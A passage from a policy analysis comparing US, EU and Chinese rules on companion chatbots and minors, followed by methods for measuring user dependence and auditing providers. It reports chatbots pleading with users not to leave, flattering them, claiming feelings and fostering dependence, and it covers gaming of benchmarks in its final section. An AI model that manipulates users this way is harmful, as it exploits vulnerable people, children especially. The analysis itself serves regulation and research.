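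| EU, KIDS Act, Article 14 | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence; reuse of earlier conversations | Minors, and anyone the provider hasn't established is an adult | Companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Proposed September 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Inducing dependence; virtual partners and relatives for minors | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |
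| Connecticut | Offering a chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Minors | Most chatbots that simulate human conversation | Takes effect in 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Harmful behaviours, through "reasonable measures" | Children | Chatbots that children use | Signed September 2026 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Everyone | All AI systems | Applies since February 2025 |

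### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), usually known as S9051B, lists twelve "unsafe" features. Seven involve simulating a person or a relationship. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has feelings. It may not imply that it is an authority figure or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not present opinions as its own, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, bring up the user's emotions unprompted or mislead minors about being a machine. The state's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

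Four more features concern encouraging self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, sexual material, and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. The twelfth is a limit on memory.

Several of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested would break these rules if a minor received them. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is clearly an emotional appeal. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify, because it relies on curiosity and doesn't clearly claim a feeling or a relationship. It also kept people talking longest, so the rules may not cover the most effective tactic.

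An operator may offer the twelve features only to users it has checked and found not to be minors. If the woman who lost her job lived in New York and hadn't shown that she was an adult, Thursday's question about how she was coping would probably break the law in two ways. It raises her feelings unprompted, and it uses personal information from an earlier session.

The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the company sells it as a companion. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit this description. Tools for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they are unable to respond on other topics. This exemption is much narrower than the one in the 2025 law. Robin, the recruitment agency's chatbot, would lose the exemption if it could also chat about a client's divorce, and the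 agency would be responsible as the operator.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Operators can't avoid this liability through their terms of use.

### The twelve-hour limit

The memory rule bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. As Brinsa notes, the rule restricts use rather than storage, and the law doesn't define a session.

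How long a chatbot can use what a child tells it depends on the missing definition of a session. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot at 8 a.m. that his parents are separating, closes the app, and opens a new conversation ten minutes later. The chatbot must already disregard what he said. But if the operator treats everything in one chat window as a single session, the chatbot can use what he said until 8 p.m.

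The limit also affects conversations that a user reopens. If the boy returns to the same window the next morning, the software will normally send the model the whole earlier conversation. The operator would have to remove the boy's news from that text or stop the model from using it. The boy could then scroll up and read his own message while the chatbot replied as if he had never written it.

"Matters personal to the user" could cover nearly everything a child says about themselves or very little. The phrase probably excludes their page number in an algebra textbook but includes their embarrassment about being behind the rest of the class, although a good tutor would take that embarrassment into account.

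### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it, and they may change it. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

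*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes two main design rules in Article 14. Article 14(1)(a) requires providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Article 14(1)(b) prohibits them by default from using information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where necessary for safety.

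The EU's rule concerns an effect, dependence, whereas New York's lists particular behaviours. A chatbot that once tells a 16-year-old that it loves jazz has probably broken New York's rule, but that one remark is unlikely to make anyone dependent. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message might look harmless by itself, but over months they could together lead the child to rely on the companion instead of on other people. The EU's rule can cover that pattern. But a provider can check a reply against New York's list in seconds, while it may need months of observation to learn whether a design creates dependence, and the answer may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

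Roeingh also criticises Article 14 for not expressly addressing how developers train models, since training can produce agreeable and human-like behaviour. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a provider that has to avoid the behaviour will have to change the training or correct its results another way.

The EU's memory rule covers more information than New York's. It applies to everything from earlier conversations, including the page of the algebra book. It also covers analysis, so it would apply to a guess such as "seems worried about money". New York's rule applies to information acquired *from the user*, and an operator might argue that this excludes its own inferences. However, a default that someone can change is weaker than a ban. If a 13-year-old can turn memory on with one tap, the rule will protect few of the children who most want a companion that knows them.

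Both rules apply to general chatbots as well as companions. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that providers have to follow them unless they have confirmed with an age check that the user is over 18. A social network or game that includes a chatbot may not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

The proposal would generally prohibit children under 13 from having social media accounts, but would let them use companions with their parents' permission. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions this reliance on parents. In a YouGov survey in France, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

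### A child with a peanut allergy

Brinsa reports an example from FPF that is a good test of the memory rules. A child tells a chatbot that she is allergic to peanuts, and the next day she asks it about a chocolate bar that contains them.

Under New York's law, the chatbot may not use her allergy to warn her, because it is health information from a previous session. The rule has no exception for safety. The operator can still reduce the danger. The chatbot can tell everyone who asks about the bar that it contains peanuts, and it can ask her whether she has any allergies, since that question concerns her health and not her feelings. Her parents could perhaps enter the allergy in the account settings, because the operator would then have acquired it from them rather than from her.

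These substitutes work best when the danger is obvious. If she asks for a quick noodle sauce, the chatbot may suggest satay and list peanuts among its nine ingredients. If every recipe came with a warning about every common allergen, she would soon scroll past it.

The EU proposal would probably let the chatbot use yesterday's information to warn the user, because the warning protects her from a serious reaction. A strict regulator might object that reusing the information wasn't *necessary* if a general warning would have been enough. A sensible reading would take into account that people overlook general warnings.

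A chatbot that is allowed to remember may still forget, as Natangelo's food allergy example illustrates. A parent who assumes that the chatbot will always remember may be taking a greater risk than one who knows it never will.

### A child who disclosed suicidal thoughts

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot one evening that she has been thinking about suicide. The next afternoon she starts a new session and asks for help writing a note to go with the guitar she is giving a friend. Giving away valued possessions can be a warning sign. A chatbot that could use the previous evening's conversation might ask her directly whether she is safe and help her reach someone, while one that couldn't would probably just write the note.

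New York's memory rule appears to bar the chatbot from using her disclosure the next day. The law also restricts unprompted questions about emotions, so an operator might train its chatbot not to ask whether she is all right. The chatbot should have responded to her disclosure on the first evening, because the 2025 law, which S9051B leaves in place, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. An operator could argue that this duty also lets it use the disclosure the next day, but neither the memory rule nor the exemptions in S9051B provide for that. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules before January.

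The EU's exception fits this case much better. Roeingh uses almost the same example to explain why the Commission's proposal allows some memory for safety. But a provider must keep a child's most sensitive disclosures to have them when they are needed, and Recital 32, which explains the memory rule, gives the accumulation of sensitive information as one reason for the rule. A provider could exploit the exception by keeping everything a child says in case it later bears on safety.

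China relies less on the chatbot's memory. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider that detects that a user intends to commit suicide must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A parent who learns of the danger on the first evening can act the next day, even if the chatbot remembers nothing. But a teenager who expects the chatbot to alert her parents may not tell it anything, and some teenagers are in danger at home.

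### When forgetting protects

Forgetting helps when a memory would carry forward a mistake or a harmful way of talking. Suppose the 15-year-old also said on the first evening that nobody at home would listen to her, and the chatbot disagreed and suggested that she try her aunt. A memory system that saves only the user's side, like one that Bensal and colleagues tested, might store "Nobody at home listens to her". The next day the model could treat this as a fact and leave her family out of its advice. Without the note, it would probably suggest telling a relative.

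Long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, lists this among its findings, and Lu and colleagues observed it in an emotional conversation. Restarting the conversation with fewer notes could restore the model's usual behaviour.

The safest design for her might therefore record only that she disclosed suicidal thoughts on a certain date, and give that record to a model that otherwise starts afresh. The record could expire after a set period, and the provider could use it for no other purpose. The EU's exception would probably allow this, but New York's text would not.

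Evidence that memory limits prevent attachment is weak, since warmth affected attachment much more than memory did in the randomised trials. Those trials studied adults for at most four weeks, so children who confide in a companion for years may respond differently. Still, present evidence supports rules on simulated relationships more than rules on memory as a way to reduce attachment.

Memory limits have better support as a way to reduce sycophancy and protect privacy, but New York's rule only partly protects privacy. An operator can store what a child confides as long as its chatbot doesn't use it, so a hacker could steal the records or the company could try to sell them in bankruptcy. Requiring deletion would prevent that, but it would also erase the note about the suicidal thoughts.

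### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services protect adults as well as children. Under Article 8, providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Another article forbids designing a service to replace real social contact or to control users' psychology.

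Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. For other companion services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and every minor the provider identifies must use a special mode with time limits. Parents can see summaries of their child's use and block particular characters. Older people may use companions freely, but providers must give them guidance on healthy use.

China bans providers from offering minors a certain kind of simulated relationship, while New York bans chatbot behaviours that might suggest one. A Chinese provider can't offer a 17-year-old a virtual brother, but it can probably offer her a friendly character that remembers her exams, since Latham & Watkins' summary lists no limit on using earlier conversations.

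The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company would worry more about the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or order it to stop offering the service.

### Connecticut and California

Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require "reasonable measures" to protect minors, for example from sexual content, rewards for prolonged use, and chatbots that discourage them from seeking an adult's help. Connecticut's law instead forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than those in the other states' laws and includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

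A language model is capable of producing almost any text, so a literal reading of "capable" could bar minors from nearly every general chatbot. The words "reasonably foreseeable" give some leeway to a provider that has tested its chatbot and added safeguards. But a provider whose tests find one harmful reply in 10,000 can then foresee that reply. Unless courts take this into account, the rule could discourage careful testing.

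Brinsa reports that California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, generally requires operators to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviours. The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits.

If all three states' laws cover a chatbot that tells a child not to confide in her parents, the reply itself could be a violation in New York. In Connecticut, a court would ask whether the provider could have foreseen that the chatbot was capable of such a reply. In California, the operator could defend itself by showing it took reasonable measures to prevent it. California's approach is fairer to a careful company, but New York's is easier to enforce because the attorney general needs only the conversation, not an account of how the company works.

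### Article 5 and the federal bills

The EU has no law specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç note, but Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits some manipulation by any AI system. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It applies only when the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

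Article 5 might help the woman if her assistant used her job loss to push her into a ruinous loan, since unemployment is part of her economic situation. It would help her less if the assistant only pleaded with her to stay. A manipulative goodbye that keeps her for about 80 seconds does not cause significant harm, and it would be hard to prove that months of them did.

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed several approaches to protecting minors. As introduced in 2025, the GUARD Act would have banned AI companions for minors. An amended version, the U.S. Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), left committee in May. The CHATBOT Act would require children under 13 to use a family account, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) combines safety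 by design and parental settings with a ban on advertising targeted at children. A House bill would make developers disable harmful design features for minors (Whitford, 2026).

The House of Representatives has also passed a package of bills called the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the EU's proposal. The R Street Institute's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* calls it government overreach that would do little to protect minors. Congress was still doing little to regulate AI when New York's governor signed S9051B in October, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026).

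### What counts as flattery

Critics of New York's law object most often to its wording. FPF asks whether a chatbot flatters a child by replying "I'm proud of you for telling me that". Many adults would say something similar to a child who had just admitted to being bullied. The reply also suggests that the chatbot feels pride, which the law separately forbids. "Telling me was a good decision" would avoid that problem, but it might still count as flattery or as the chatbot's own opinion.

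The law applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in a conversation, so a single reply might violate it. This would be a harsh standard for software that behaves unpredictably. After a long session, one of the models that Ding and colleagues tested named Python as its favourite programming language, a harmless answer that could be illegal if the user were a 16-year-old in New York.

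The wording of S9051B leaves open how to count violations, and the maximum penalty depends heavily on the count. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and flatters them in one reply out of a thousand. If a court counts every flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty is 1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million a day. If it counts the underlying design feature once, the maximum is $25,000.

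Supporters can answer that consumer law has always relied on broad words such as "unfair", because companies find ways around narrow ones. Companies also already treat flattery as a recognizable problem. OpenAI has withdrawn a model for being too sycophantic, and developers routinely test for sycophancy. The attorney general can also publish rules and is unlikely to sue over a preference for Python. This last reply is the weakest, since a small company can't plan its product around an official's good sense. Some supporters also want clearer rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes Article 14 but asks for clear definitions and independent verification.

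### Free speech

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. Courts could well block these laws. The Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026), promoting the House KIDS Act, wrote that courts had blocked most state online safety laws for children. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. New York describes its targets as design features but defines most of them by what the chatbot's outputs express, so a court may treat a ban on outputs that express opinions as a ban on speech.

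Supporters can reply that nobody is expressing an opinion when software tells a child that the software is lonely. The order in *Garcia* left open whether chatbot output is speech. Even if it is, the state has a stronger interest in stopping a company from deceiving a 12-year-old than in stopping a novelist from upsetting one. The rules against claiming to be human or to have feelings probably have the best chance of surviving, because they concern false statements by a company's product, while the rule against opinions is harder to defend.

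JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features rather than content. A limit on memory seems to follow this advice, since it restricts what the software may use rather than what it may express. Such a limit still might not survive a court challenge, because the Supreme Court has struck down a Vermont law that restricted how drug companies could use pharmacy records in their marketing.

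EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also warns that the House bill may lead platforms that fear lawsuits to remove lawful discussions that teenagers need, such as advice about a parent's gambling. An operator nervous about New York's law might likewise have its chatbot avoid family problems altogether with anyone who hasn't proved their age, even though the law doesn't forbid chatbots to discuss gambling.

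### Age checks and lost usefulness

S9051B will require adults in New York to prove their age or use the version for children. Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must generally delete the information they collect immediately after the check. A user's own statement about their age counts only if they claim to be a minor.

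In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea copied from social media law and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Age checks will also misclassify some users. If a method wrongly classed 2% of five million adults as minors, 100,000 people would lose features they were entitled to until they verified their age another way. Some may not want to do so, because a chatbot holds more information about their private lives than most websites do.

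Asking users their age without checking it has failed, at least in France. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds in the YouGov survey, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most of these services' terms exclude children under 13. In a New York State Senate press release, James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported age checks that protect privacy. New York's deletion rule and anonymous option are reasonable attempts to provide that protection, but they don't help someone who doubts that the company will comply.

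How much these laws reduce chatbots' usefulness depends on how operators respond. The Business Council (2026), which represents employers in New York, warned that an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC says the final law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. Most teenagers use AI for practical tasks, and 89% of those in the French survey who were familiar with AI named at least one benefit.

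But a chatbot can explain fractions without flattery, feelings or opinions. The law would limit a tutor more if it remembers a pupil's dyslexia, which is health information. The teenager whose father gambles would also have to explain the situation again at every session. A narrow exception for information that a minor asks the chatbot to remember, with a parent's agreement where that is safe, would preserve much of the benefit of memory. The exception would also weaken the rule for children whose parents agree to everything.

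### Limits for adults

Most of these limits protect only minors, partly for good reasons. Children are less able to judge a persona or consent to a relationship with one, and we already restrict what companies may sell them. Legal strategy is another reason, since a general ban on affectionate chatbots would be much harder to defend in an American court. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, partly because the law aimed to protect children.

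Adults have allegedly suffered some of the same harms, however. Some of the wrongful death cases against OpenAI concern adults. The experiments on goodbyes and sycophancy also used adults or simulated adults, so the evidence doesn't suggest that people become immune to these designs at eighteen.

China's ban on inducing dependence applies to everyone, which protects adults as well as children but gives officials a say in which relationships are too close. To comply, a provider might make its companion chatbot colder to a housebound man who has considered the alternatives and prefers talking to it. He would lose something he values because officials disapprove of his attachment to it.

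A ban on manipulation is easier to justify, because it would stop a chatbot from pleading with adults to stay without limiting how long they can talk to it. An exception could allow such pleading in fiction that the user has chosen, provided that the chatbot stops when the user tries to leave or cut down. Article 5 could cover the worst cases, but a rule aimed at the design itself wouldn't require users to prove significant harm.

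Adults should be able to choose whether to limit a chatbot's memory. The woman may want her assistant to know about her job loss for months, and a twelve-hour rule would make her explain it again every morning. Lawmakers could still require an easy way to turn memory off without losing the rest of the service. New York's law may create such an option by accident, because an adult who dislikes being flattered and remembered can decline to prove her age.

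## How dependence is measured and providers are checked

A reviewer at the woman's provider who read Thursday's reply, in which the assistant asked how she was coping before suggesting lentils, would probably approve it. By September the assistant may have asked some version of that question a hundred times, and she may have stopped phoning her sister, even though each of those replies would pass the same review.

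In January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A regulator enforcing a law against inducing dependence needs a way to detect such patterns, and most of the evidence is on the providers' servers.

### Asking users

The simplest way to measure dependence is to ask people about it. In LLM-D12, a questionnaire reproduced in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), people rate statements about the chatbot they use most, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement is "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". Another is "I share details about my private life with it", but someone who uses a chatbot as a diary could strongly agree with that and not be dependent on it.

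Questionnaires can also miss people who are dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants classed as dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence. They may have been embarrassed, or the statements may have been too strong. One, from a scale of affective dependence, is about whether people could "bear the loss" of access.

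Some people agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) therefore includes reversed statements, such as one that losing access to the AI would cause no distress. Reversed statements don't help measure dependence in people who don't realise how much they would miss the AI until it changes or disappears.

### Counting hours

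A provider knows when people use its chatbot and for how long, so it could flag anyone who talks for two hours without a break. China's rules use the same interval for reminders to users who show signs of dependence. But this test would flag a translator who works with a chatbot all morning and miss a man who sends it four messages each night instead of talking to his wife. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' over-reliance on companion chatbots, defines dependence partly by what became secondary to using the chatbot, which usage records can't show.

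Combining chat records with questionnaires helps measure dependence. In a study described by the MIT Media Lab, researchers matched features of people's ChatGPT conversations with the same people's survey answers. A provider could use this method to learn whether its heaviest users are also seeing less of their friends.

### Searching conversations for signs

A classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, can look for signs of dependence in what people write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* defines 14 behaviours for classifiers to find, such as claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. The researchers first had people label 114 conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm that the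 researchers could link to the relationship with the AI appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

The 63.2% figure doesn't mean that most of these people were dependent. The most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, and a user who asked a companion about its "life as a spy" counted as treating it as a genuine companion. The researchers treat the behaviours as signs of risk, especially when they recur or combine, not as proof of dependence.

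Classifiers built on three openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They missed every example of the other two, which were saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. These two behaviours are among the clearest signs of dependence, but the collection contained only six examples of them in total. The collection also included few long relationships. Of the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering a few hours or less.

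### Simulated users

Researchers can also test a chatbot before anyone becomes dependent on it, by having another model play the user. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four adults, including a recently widowed retiree. In most conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as more human, grew more attached to it, relied on it more, or did all three. A model also scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour).

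The eight models in the test were available in April 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.14, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.26. GPT-5 averaged 0.40, Gemini 3 Flash 0.82 and an older version of Grok 0.99.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, so it might have favoured models from its own family, a kind of bias that *CompanionBench* (2026) warns about. But GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations and ranked the models in almost the same order. The scores themselves differed much more. In ordinary conversations, without escalation, Claude's average score was 0.29 and GPT-5.2's was 1.21. A regulator could therefore use this test to rank chatbots, but whether a chatbot met a legal limit of, say, 1.0 would depend heavily on which judge the regulator chose.

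*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. In the part of the benchmark on emotional dependence, the models avoided harmful behaviours, such as expressing love or undermining the user's other relationships, only 35.0% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 59.7%. The models claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults.

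These figures don't show how often the behaviours occur in everyday use, because the researchers told the simulated user to keep pressing when the model resisted. Some of the criteria may also be too strict. The models invited the user to continue or come back in all but 1.7% of conversations, but an invitation such as "Let me know how it goes" can be simple courtesy.

Neither benchmark comes close to simulating months of use. Conversations lasted at most 12 exchanges in CoMPASS and six in ImpactBench. A better test would run over many sessions with the product's own memory switched on. The simulated user might mention in the third session that a friend has invited her to dinner, turn the friend down in the tenth, and ask in the thirtieth whether she needs friends at all. OpenAI reports in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it is developing tests that simulate extended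 conversations about mental health. Even a very long simulation shows only how the chatbot behaves, so measuring its effect on people still requires studies of real users.

### What companies have reported

The best-known estimate of dependence comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs it was looking for, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It had outside mental health experts review its definitions, then used the guide to estimate how common the signs were in real conversations.

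Platformer reported that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, but it gave no new estimate of attachment in its update that month.

OpenAI called its figures initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. It didn't publish how often its method misses attached users or counts users who aren't attached. Clinicians also differed over whether the model's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, agreeing with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

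Anthropic's figures come from about 1.5 million Claude conversations in one week of December 2025. After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining one from "none" to "severe" on several measures. The researchers checked its ratings against human labels. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Severe reliance or dependency, which includes statements such as "I can't get through my day without you", appeared in about 1 in 2,500.

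We can't tell from these figures whether dependence is more common among users of ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI's main figure is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If everyone has 20 conversations a week and dependent users show dependence in all 20, then 1 in 2,500 conversations means 1 in 2,500 people. If they show it in only one, it means 1 in 125.

### How many warnings would be wrong

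Suppose a provider has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are dependent. Its classifier flags 90% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). Both rates are invented, and would be good for a condition this vaguely defined.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
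| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 88% of the people it flags are not dependent. This happens because there are so many more of them that even 1% far outnumber the dependent users. If *p* is the share of users who are dependent, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase this share from 12% to 57%, while raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would barely change it.

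The same problem affects the published classifiers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose a classifier finds 16 of the 20 such messages in a set of 100 and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80. Then 80% of its flags are right, which is close to the best results for detecting emotional dependence. But emotional dependence appeared in only about 14 of every 1,000 user messages in the full collection. With the same error rates, the classifier would find 11 of those 14 and wrongly flag 49 other messages. It might do somewhat better in practice, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult.

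The harm from these mistakes depends on what the provider does with a flag. Offering a break does little harm to a wrongly flagged user. If the provider instead made the assistant colder or contacted a relative, this would affect more than seven people who didn't need it for every one who might. A second check could remove many false alarms, but a human reviewer would have to read private conversations, and a second classifier might make the same errors on the same words.

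False alarms also distort estimates of how common dependence is. The provider in the example flags 1.1% of its users, more than seven times the true share. It could correct for this if it knew its error rates. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether a company's figure rose because more users became dependent or because its classifier became more sensitive.

### What regulators would see

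China requires the most detailed reports. Latham & Watkins explain that a provider of emotional companions must assess its service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider identifies and responds to crises and handles complaints. Officials review the reports in writing each year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

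Officials would learn from these reports that people spend three hours a day with a companion, but not necessarily what it says to keep them talking. The provider writes the assessment and isn't required to include the conversations. Officials may inspect a provider on site if it has failed to do an assessment.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require providers to assess a chatbot's risks to minors before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring is more likely than the initial assessment to reveal dependence, but Roeingh notes that the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from it. EU law generally defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and limited revenue or assets, and a company that small can run a companion app used by a great many children. Providers would also carry out both the assessment and the monitoring themselves, so a regulator would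 need the power to demand the underlying tests to judge whether a provider had checked thoroughly.

The independent audits under California's SB 1119 address this weakness, but how much they reveal will depend on the auditor's access. An auditor who can run long simulated conversations and examine usage records can find out whether a company's plan for dependent users works, whereas reading the company's policies can only confirm that it has one.

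The state's earlier law, SB 243, requires much less. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The reports may not contain personal information, and the law doesn't require operators to measure dependence. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, since 50,000 could mean many users were in danger or the operator's classifier produced many false alarms.

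On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that could shape how the state enforces its companion law from 2027. Tobey and colleagues report that the law, like those in Georgia and Oregon, requires procedures for escalating the response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. To notice repeated signs, a provider has to connect what a user wrote on different occasions. Similar records of conversations over time could reveal growing dependence, so it would be useful for Colorado's final rules to require providers to keep them and give the attorney general summaries.

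### Letting researchers in

Regulators will need outside researchers to tell them which patterns matter. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the study for Virginia's legislature, finds that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. It recommends requiring transparency by law, partly because voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers never saw the conversations, only grouped descriptions and totals. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy, but the researchers were free to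 publish unflattering findings.

This protected users well. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and failed. But the researchers couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations, so mistakes were hard to catch. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. A study that asked how each user was becoming dependent would therefore greatly exaggerate dependence.

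The system is also poorly suited to studying dependence. Each study used a new random sample, so nobody could follow the same person from March to September. The system left out groups with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. At the rate Anthropic found in December, a sample of 250,000 would contain only about 100 conversations showing severe dependency. Once the system divided these by topic, many groups might be too small to report.

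Giving researchers complete histories would solve these problems but expose the most intimate conversations of people who may be in distress. It would be better to ask volunteers to share several months of conversations with an independent institution and answer regular questions about their lives. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used donated conversations in this way and analysed them on the researchers' own computers rather than sending them to another AI company. However, volunteers may not be typical. In the survey that collected those conversations, 167 of 303 users agreed to share theirs, and people ashamed of their dependence may be the least willing.

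### Training for the test

Once a score matters to regulators or customers, providers have a reason to improve the score instead of the product. If a test rewards chatbots for encouraging people to see their friends, a provider could train its assistant to add "You deserve connection with others too" to every emotional conversation and change nothing else. In one ImpactBench conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have passed a test that checked only for disclosure that it lacked human empathy, even though it also called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

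The wrong measure could make chatbots worse. *CompanionBench* points out that a single score for warmth or empathy rewards sycophancy. Users' ratings have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below the usual level when people seemed to have acted on distorted values or sent messages they later regretted, but not when they had acted on false beliefs.

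Singh and colleagues have published their code and instructions, which lets anyone check their results but also lets providers train chatbots on the same scenarios. An auditor could publish its methods and some example scenarios, but keep the rest secret and replace them regularly. It should also check whether better scores correspond to better lives for users, for example by asking volunteers each month how often they see friends and whether they have tried and failed to use the chatbot less. If a chatbot's score improved for a year while more of its users reported failing to cut down, the auditor would have good reason to stop relying on the score.
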